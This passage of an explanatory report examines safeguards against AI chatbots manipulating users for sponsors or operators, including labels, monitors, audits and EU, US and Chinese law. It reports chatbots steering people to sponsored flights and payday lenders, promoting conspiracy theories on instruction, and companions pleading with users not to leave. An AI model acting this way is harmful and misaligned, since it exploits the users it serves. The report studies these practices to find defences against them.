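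The country where a companion app's owner is based determines which government can demand its data or put pressure on the owner. Talkie, one of the apps in the audit of manipulative goodbyes, comes from MiniMax, a company based in Shanghai, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American companies have to obey American warrants, including some they are not allowed to disclose, so users elsewhere have a similar reason for concern. These laws make such demands possible, but they are not evidence that a state has used a companion to influence its users. A domestic owner with strong political opinions could also use a companion this way, without any foreign government's involvement.

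## Disclosure, separation and auditing

The simplest safeguard against a hidden goal is to tell the user about it. A company can also keep the goal away from the model, and outsiders can try to check that it has done so. Each measure would reduce some of the effects researchers have found, but not others.

### What a label tells people

Users can learn from a label that they are talking to an AI, that someone has paid for a recommendation, or that the chatbot is trying to change their minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a banner marking the chatbot's replies as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would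 argue for and an order to hide its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, by 13.1 among those who saw the AI label and by 6.3 among those who had read the instructions. The AI label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

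A general warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the replies may emphasise one side. This reduced the chatbots' influence by 48% on average, and also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The 48% figure is less solid than it sounds because it averages percentages across topics. People without a warning moved by about 8 points out of 100, and the warning reduced that by about 2 points. The warning did not significantly lower trust in AI generally, so it need not put people off useful chatbots.

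In both experiments, people read the notice just before a conversation they had agreed to have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that its effect may weaken once people see such notices every day. Disclosure also relies on the operator's honesty, which hurts campaigns as it does advertisers. People who had read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

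Warning labels do much less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again than those who did not, but they were about as sure that they had been right and no more willing to make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

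The banner did not make people feel any less understood by the chatbot, which may be why it failed. People can also discount a one-sided argument about housing more easily than agreement with what they already thought.

"Sponsored" labels had at most a modest effect in the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but did not realise that the chatbot's descriptions were part of the promotion. A label on one novel does not reveal that the chatbot has made the other four sound dull. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

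### Warnings during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that does not depend on the operator's honesty. The monitor, a separate program, reads the conversation and uses an animated dog to warn the user when it detects one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics at set points.

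Participants without the monitor followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Those who received warnings during the conversation followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

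The failure of advance training is surprising because similar training works against misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which such training helped people tell reliable from unreliable content. Most of that research used fixed items such as social media posts. In a conversation, manipulative replies are mixed with useful ones, and the user is focused on a task such as planning a trip.

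Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, although they could at any time. The warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Measuring only whether users noticed anything would have made the monitor look useless.

### Keeping commercial information out

Labels and warnings leave the persuasion in place, so users have to resist it themselves. Structural separation removes the cause of the persuasion, because the part of the system that makes recommendations never receives the sponsor's name, the commission or an instruction to sell. OpenAI says that advertising in ChatGPT works this way.

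In the book and drug experiments, chatbots changed their recommendations when given instructions to sell, or even just an advertisement in their input. This suggests that separation could prevent much of this influence. Salvi and colleagues propose making separation mandatory for shopping assistants, but nobody seems to have measured its effect in a real product.

Separation has to cover the choice of sources as well as the wording of the answer. Qiu and Mei point out that an AI agent may search Expedia instead of Booking.com, for example. If a commercial deal determines that choice, the model can fairly compare the hotels it finds and still never mention a cheaper one elsewhere. Separation also doesn't protect against outsiders who write web pages to influence chatbots. And it makes little sense for a phone company's chatbot that exists to sell the company's contracts.

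An outsider can test separation without seeing inside the system. If the model making recommendations never receives commercial information, changing the advertising should not change its answers. An auditor could buy advertising for a hotel chain in randomly chosen weeks and ask the chatbot the same travel questions every week. If the chatbot recommended the chain more often in the weeks with advertising, the separation would have failed.

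For such a test, the auditor would need about 770 conversations with the advertising and 770 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 26% in how often the chatbot recommends the chain. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000 of each. The test would also miss a preference that training had built into the model, because that preference would be present with or without the advertising.

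An agent's memory also needs limits. Qiu and Mei warn that a commercial association saved there can influence every later conversation, with no further payment and no expiry date. A company could delete notes after a time or keep them out of recommendations. Mireshghallah's agents made more expensive choices for wealthier users, and blocking financial details worked well against this. Limits on memory would not have helped in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, because the customers mentioned their money troubles in the same message as their question.

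### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also protect themselves by asking differently. In May 2026 Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test, in which a travel website's prompt favours sponsored airlines, and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. These are the shares of replies that recommended the sponsored flight:

| Customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
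|---|---|---|
| No addition | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

An operator's system prompt telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table lowered it to zero.

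However, the successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, so the table may have contributed little. Price is a good way to choose between two flights with similar schedules, but it doesn't help someone find a good novel. The researchers also gave every model both flights, whereas a chatbot that searches for its own options could leave the cheaper one out of the table.

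The method also relies on customers who suspect a slant and know what to ask. Someone in financial trouble may be unable to shop around. When payday lenders sponsored the chatbot, the two OpenAI models promoted them to such people in all 200 replies, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues conclude that only better model training would prevent this. If many customers began asking for tables, an operator could also write a system prompt that slants the tables.

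### Detecting inserted advertisements

An ad blocker for chatbots would have to recognise advertising from the text alone. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from AI search engines. A language model had inserted an advertisement into about a third of these answers. The researchers then had newer models write advertisements for the same products in different styles, some of them covert.

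The simplest good detector looks only at which words appear in a sentence. It found 91% of the advertisements in the familiar style but only 43% of the new covert ones. The best detector, a larger model that judges each word in context, still found about 99%. Small detectors could run on a phone without sending private conversations to another company, but they were the easiest to evade.

The word-based detector also wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary answers. If one answer in 100 contained a covert advertisement, more than nine in ten of this detector's alarms would be false, compared with just under a fifth of the best detector's.

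All of these advertisements promoted a product or service, and a model had added them to finished answers. When a chatbot slants an answer by leaving out a price, there is no added text for a detector to find. Qiu and Mei argue that an auditor can recognise that kind of slant only by comparing the answer with the one the chatbot would have given without the commercial influence.

### Prompts, test accounts and logs

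Publishing system prompts would expose the crudest hidden goals, such as a sentence telling the chatbot to sell Plus. Anthropic and xAI publish the prompts for their own chatbots, but not the prompts that thousands of other businesses write for the same models. Readers also cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. Even a genuine prompt may not reveal how a chatbot will behave. Grok 4, for example, looked up Elon Musk's opinions without any instruction to do so.

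Auditors can instead test what a chatbot does, using simulated accounts like the 91 in the ChatGPT audit. They need to repeat the tests, because an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes and might do so just before an election. But simulated accounts lack the months of shared history that affect a companion chatbot's replies. Auditors also cannot tell from these accounts what the chatbot would have said without the commercial influence. They could compare ChatGPT's free plan with a plan that has no advertisements, but the replies might differ because the plans offer different models.

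Access to logs would solve much of this problem. A complete log records the system prompt, the notes from memory and the web pages the model received before each reply. An auditor could check it for commercial information, then run the same conversation many times with and without the suspect instruction. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of a sales goal this way, but they wrote the prompts themselves. Companies have good reason to be careful with logs, which contain everything users have confided. Logs also would not reveal a bias that came from training.

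### What developers promise

Developers have published rules against manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views among the rules that operators cannot override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers more cases. It requires the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also bars operators from turning Claude against its users' basic interests.

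Training can make a model refuse to manipulate people, but a developer's published rules are not a reliable way to tell whether its models will refuse. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories as instructed, even though its developer has detailed rules on honesty. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories.

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk that could block a release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas and omits persuasion. Recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, according to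 Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rise of one level could have stopped a release under the old policy.

OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures apply to how people use a model after its release and do not require the company to find out beforehand how persuasive it is. Experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected strongly to dropping persuasion.

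By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

OpenAI's policy may change again. In May, OpenAI published an additional framework to meet Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

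Thresholds for severe harm would not cover most of the measured effects. A chatbot can talk customers into a worse phone contract, or keep a lonely person chatting for another minute, and stay well below such a threshold. These thresholds are better suited to a future model that is far more persuasive than today's.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Effect addressed | Evidence | Main gap |
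|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying "AI" | Political persuasion, flattery | No detectable reduction | People already know |
| Notice of intent to persuade | Political persuasion | Reduced it by roughly half in two papers | May wear off; similar warnings failed against flattery |
| "Sponsored" label | Steered purchases | 61% to 56%, possibly by chance | Does not expose slanted wording |
| Warning during the chat | Following steered advice | 72% to 54% in a small trial | Needs an accurate, independent monitor |
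| Training users beforehand | Following steered advice | No significant effect in the same trial | Hard to apply in mid-conversation |
| Structural separation | Sponsored recommendations | Indirect, from experiments with and without a sales goal | Sellers' own chatbots; bias from training |
| Limits on memory | Dearer choices for wealthy users | Blocking financial details largely removed them | What users say in the current chat |
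| Request for a table | Sponsored flights | 47% to 1% in ten models | Needs a wary user and a clear criterion |
| Advertisement detectors | Advertisements inserted in answers | Found 43% to 99% of new covert ones | Omissions; false alarms |
| Published prompts | Hidden instructions | Effect on users untested | Readers cannot verify them |
| Simulated accounts | Slanted answers, unequal advertising | Found more advertising for poorer profiles | No long history; small slants need huge samples |
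| Access to logs | Slant from prompts, memory or sources | Untested on commercial services | Privacy; bias from training |
| Developers' rules | Obeying an operator's hidden goal | Some models refuse, others comply | Rules do not predict behaviour |
| Risk thresholds | Severe, large-scale manipulation | Effect on users untested | Ignore everyday steering |

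## Laws on manipulation and companions

Companies can drop voluntary safeguards, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release, but laws are harder to escape. The European Union bans AI manipulation that causes significant harm, older consumer laws cover deceptive selling, and a few newer laws cover AI companions. These laws don't cover much of the influence that researchers have measured.

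### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. To punish a company, an authority must show that the company marketed or used an AI system that employed a forbidden technique. The technique must have distorted someone's behaviour or been intended to, and significant harm must have resulted or been reasonably likely. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how to interpret each element. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that every case needs its own assessment.

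The forbidden techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Subliminal techniques include flashing images too briefly to notice, as James Vicary claimed to have done in his cinema, and misdirection, which is drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A sales reply that emphasizes a data limit and leaves out the price might qualify.

Under the guidelines, a system can manipulate "purposefully" even if no person intended it to, for example if it learned to manipulate from its training data or from human ratings. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to encourage susceptible users to do harmful things. The ban could apply to that model if a company released it. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

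A technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation was personalised. Randomised experiments can provide part of the proof. In the book experiment, instructions to persuade changed the choices of at least a third of shoppers. Sales figures alone cannot establish whether those shoppers could still make an informed decision, because that is a legal judgement.

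Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the guidelines also require a material effect on each individual. A company that costs a million customers $3 each has probably not broken Article 5, although Akbulut and colleagues had good reason to worry about small harms that add up.

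According to examples in the guidelines, the ban could cover an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, if this may lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover a companion that is just human-like and engaging, as long as it avoids other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

A second ban in Article 5 covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and heavy debt or temporary unemployment may count. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely, but the first ban may cover AI that exploits it.

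Fines for either offence can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) helps explain why. The rules on enforcement applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still designating the authorities responsible. The Commission concluded that Article 5 already covers the worst manipulative designs, and that it should monitor companions and collect more evidence.

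A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly where people cannot reasonably detect it. It has little bearing on whether a chatbot talks one customer into the wrong phone contract. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like Article 5, defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code partly restores the assessment of persuasion that OpenAI had dropped.

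### European consumer law, present and proposed

Consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it is enough that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if it causes no significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The directive also bans search results that hide paid placement, and it restricts sellers who exploit a customer's misfortune.

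On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It is uncertain whether an "interface" includes the wording of a chatbot's reply. This matters because a chatbot can manipulate people without any misleading button or countdown timer.

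Two definitions in the proposal would help users of chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, so the law could apply to a chatbot that keeps people talking without selling them anything. People could also count as vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not only because of a category such as age. Both definitions would write into law how authorities and courts now interpret the current directive.

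The proposal also covers AI agents that buy things for people. Users would choose whether to approve every purchase, only certain kinds or none. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the seller of the agent would also have to disclose information, a requirement intended to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

The Commission's impact assessment favoured banning personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans only advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the package but argues that it still leaves users too much of the work of protecting themselves. The experiments support this criticism, since few people notice when a chatbot steers them.

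### American consumer law

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Its main tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An omission can also be deceptive, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to disclose that they paid for an endorsement unless people would already assume it. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied this principle to chatbots, writing that people should know if a reply steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

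A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so this rule suits everyday steering better than Article 5 does. The FTC has already used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

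These American rules apply to commerce. The EU's Article 5 also covers other kinds of decisions, so it could in principle apply to a chatbot that manipulates voters, if someone could prove significant harm.

### Rules for companions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders are part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

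New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

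California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements but adds more protection for minors. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the companion must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

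Both states require notices similar to the AI label that failed to reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The notices may help someone who believes a companion is conscious, but neither law bans companion messages that beg the person to stay.

Bills in Congress would go further for children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over harm from defective AI systems, as they can sue carmakers over faulty cars. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also plans a federal law that would override state AI laws, with an exemption for child safety.

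China has addressed emotional manipulation more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace human contact, control users' minds or make them dependent. It also forbade emotional traps that induce users to make unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companion services had to be easy to leave and had to stop when a user asked to end the conversation. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

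The best-known penalty against a companion's owner was for breaches of data protection law, not manipulation. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, explaining its practices badly and having no effective way to check users' ages. The authority could find these failures in Luka's documents and sign-up process, so it did not need to prove that Replika had influenced anyone.

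### Three cases

The rules are easier to compare when applied to three situations that researchers have tested. In the first, a chatbot steers a shopper to a sponsored book without disclosing the sponsorship. In the second, an airline's chatbot uses a customer's shortage of money to recommend a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. In the third, a companion chatbot answers a user's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

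| Case | Rule | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored book | EU consumer law | The shop hid a paid promotion |
| Sponsored book | FTC Act, deception | A reasonable shopper would think the advice independent, and this would matter to their choice |
| Voucher | EU consumer law | The airline knowingly exploited a hardship serious enough to impair the customer's judgement |
| Voucher | EU AI Act | The hardship is a specific economic situation, and exploiting it distorted the choice and caused significant harm |
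| Voucher | FTC Act, unfairness | Customers lost a substantial sum in total and could not reasonably have avoided it |
| Pleading companion | EU AI Act | The pleading impaired the user's decision and was likely to cause significant harm |
| Pleading companion | China's 2025 draft | The user asked to leave and the service obstructed them |
| Pleading companion | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The pleading is part of an interface likely to manipulate consumers |

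Consumer law is the shopper's best legal option. An investigator who could read the system prompt and the shop's contract with the sponsor would have most of the evidence. But the shop could comply by labelling the recommendation as sponsored, and most of the steering would continue. The AI Act would hardly help, because its ban on manipulation depends on significant harm, which buying a novel is unlikely to cause.

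The voucher case is stronger because the loss is $270 and the customer can least afford it. An authority might consider that loss significant for someone deeply in debt, but "money is extremely tight" may not establish a specific economic situation. Under consumer law, the airline could object that no employee knew about the customer's trouble. It would have a weak case if it denied all responsibility for the chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a passenger. An American airline could also argue that the customer could easily have avoided the loss, since anyone can see that $420 is more than $150. If the airline owed the refund because it had cancelled the flight, EU law would allow a voucher only with the passenger's signed agreement, but a chatbot that can persuade the customer to take the voucher can probably get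 the signature too.

A companion's plea not to leave is the hardest to punish. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, it delayed people by less than half a minute, which no authority would call a significant harm. A case under the AI Act would need evidence that repeated pleading made people dependent or ill, which existing trials do not provide. The California and New York laws would apply only if the operator had also failed to give the required notices or neglected its suicide procedure. China's draft fits best because its wording required no proof of harm, but a regulator would have to decide whether one sad sentence obstructs a user who can still close the app.

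### A duty of loyalty

Most of these rules require someone to prove that a chatbot misled, pressured or harmed a person. A duty of loyalty would focus on the company's conflict of interest. In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, as an estate agent does for someone selling a house. The agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit secretly from the work. An agent who takes a hidden commission breaks this duty even if the principal gets a good deal.

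Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that computer science has no equivalent of this duty and that developers should include it in the values they train models to follow. They do not want courts to treat software like a human agent, because incentives and penalties are a poor way to control a program. Other scholars would place the duty on companies. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online businesses should have duties to the people whose data they hold, similar to those doctors and lawyers have to their patients and clients. The comparison suits chatbots better than it does most websites, because people tell chatbots their problems and ask for advice.

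A duty of loyalty on companies would make the shopper's case much simpler. If the shop offered its chatbot as an independent adviser but secretly had it serve a sponsor, the system prompt would be enough to prove disloyalty, and nobody would need to estimate what the shopper lost. The company behind the companion would face a similar case if its documents showed that it had designed the pleading to sell more subscriptions.

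Critics object that loyalty is too vague a standard. A lonely user may want to talk all night and regret it in the morning, and it is unclear whether a loyal companion should keep talking. Human advisers face the same problem, and courts have dealt with it mainly by policing conflicts of interest rather than deciding what the best advice would have been. An auditor could check for such conflicts by running a conversation with and without the operator's goal, as Jiang and colleagues did.

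It is also uncertain which chatbots the duty should cover. Customers don't expect a phone company's chatbot to recommend a rival's contract, so the duty makes more sense for general assistants and companions. A shop's chatbot is harder to classify if the shop calls it "your personal adviser". Lawmakers could make the duty depend on how the company presents the chatbot, but companies might then change the description to avoid the duty.

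Advertising creates a more practical conflict. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. A strict duty of loyalty to users could also end free services funded by advertising. Investment advisers may legally have many conflicts of interest if the client gives informed consent, but disclosure alone would probably protect chatbot users poorly. A better compromise would let companies sell labelled advertisements beside an answer but forbid payment to influence the answer itself. OpenAI already promises this separation in ChatGPT, so in its case the duty would mainly let outsiders enforce that promise.

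In the United States, the duty would also have to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts give advertising less protection than political speech and give misleading advertising none. A rule against secret commissions therefore has a good chance of surviving, but a rule against one-sided political arguments has very little. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, although supporters of the duty can point out that lawyers and investment advisers owe duties of loyalty and also work mainly by speaking.

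American courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court could rule on the question. Users have an interest in hearing answers that the government has not restricted, even if a chatbot has no right to speak.

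The most serious objection to a broad duty of loyalty is that a regulator with the power to decide whether advice is loyal could punish answers that the government dislikes. China's draft companion rules combined user protection with control of speech by banning both emotional traps and content that endangers national security. American agencies already require the models they buy to meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", and a broad duty of loyalty could extend similar pressure to the chatbots everyone else uses.

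A duty that covered only payments and attempts to prolong use would reduce this danger, because a regulator would examine contracts, system prompts and design documents and would not have to judge whether an answer about a war or an election was right. But it would not cover an owner who slants a chatbot's political answers out of conviction rather than for money.
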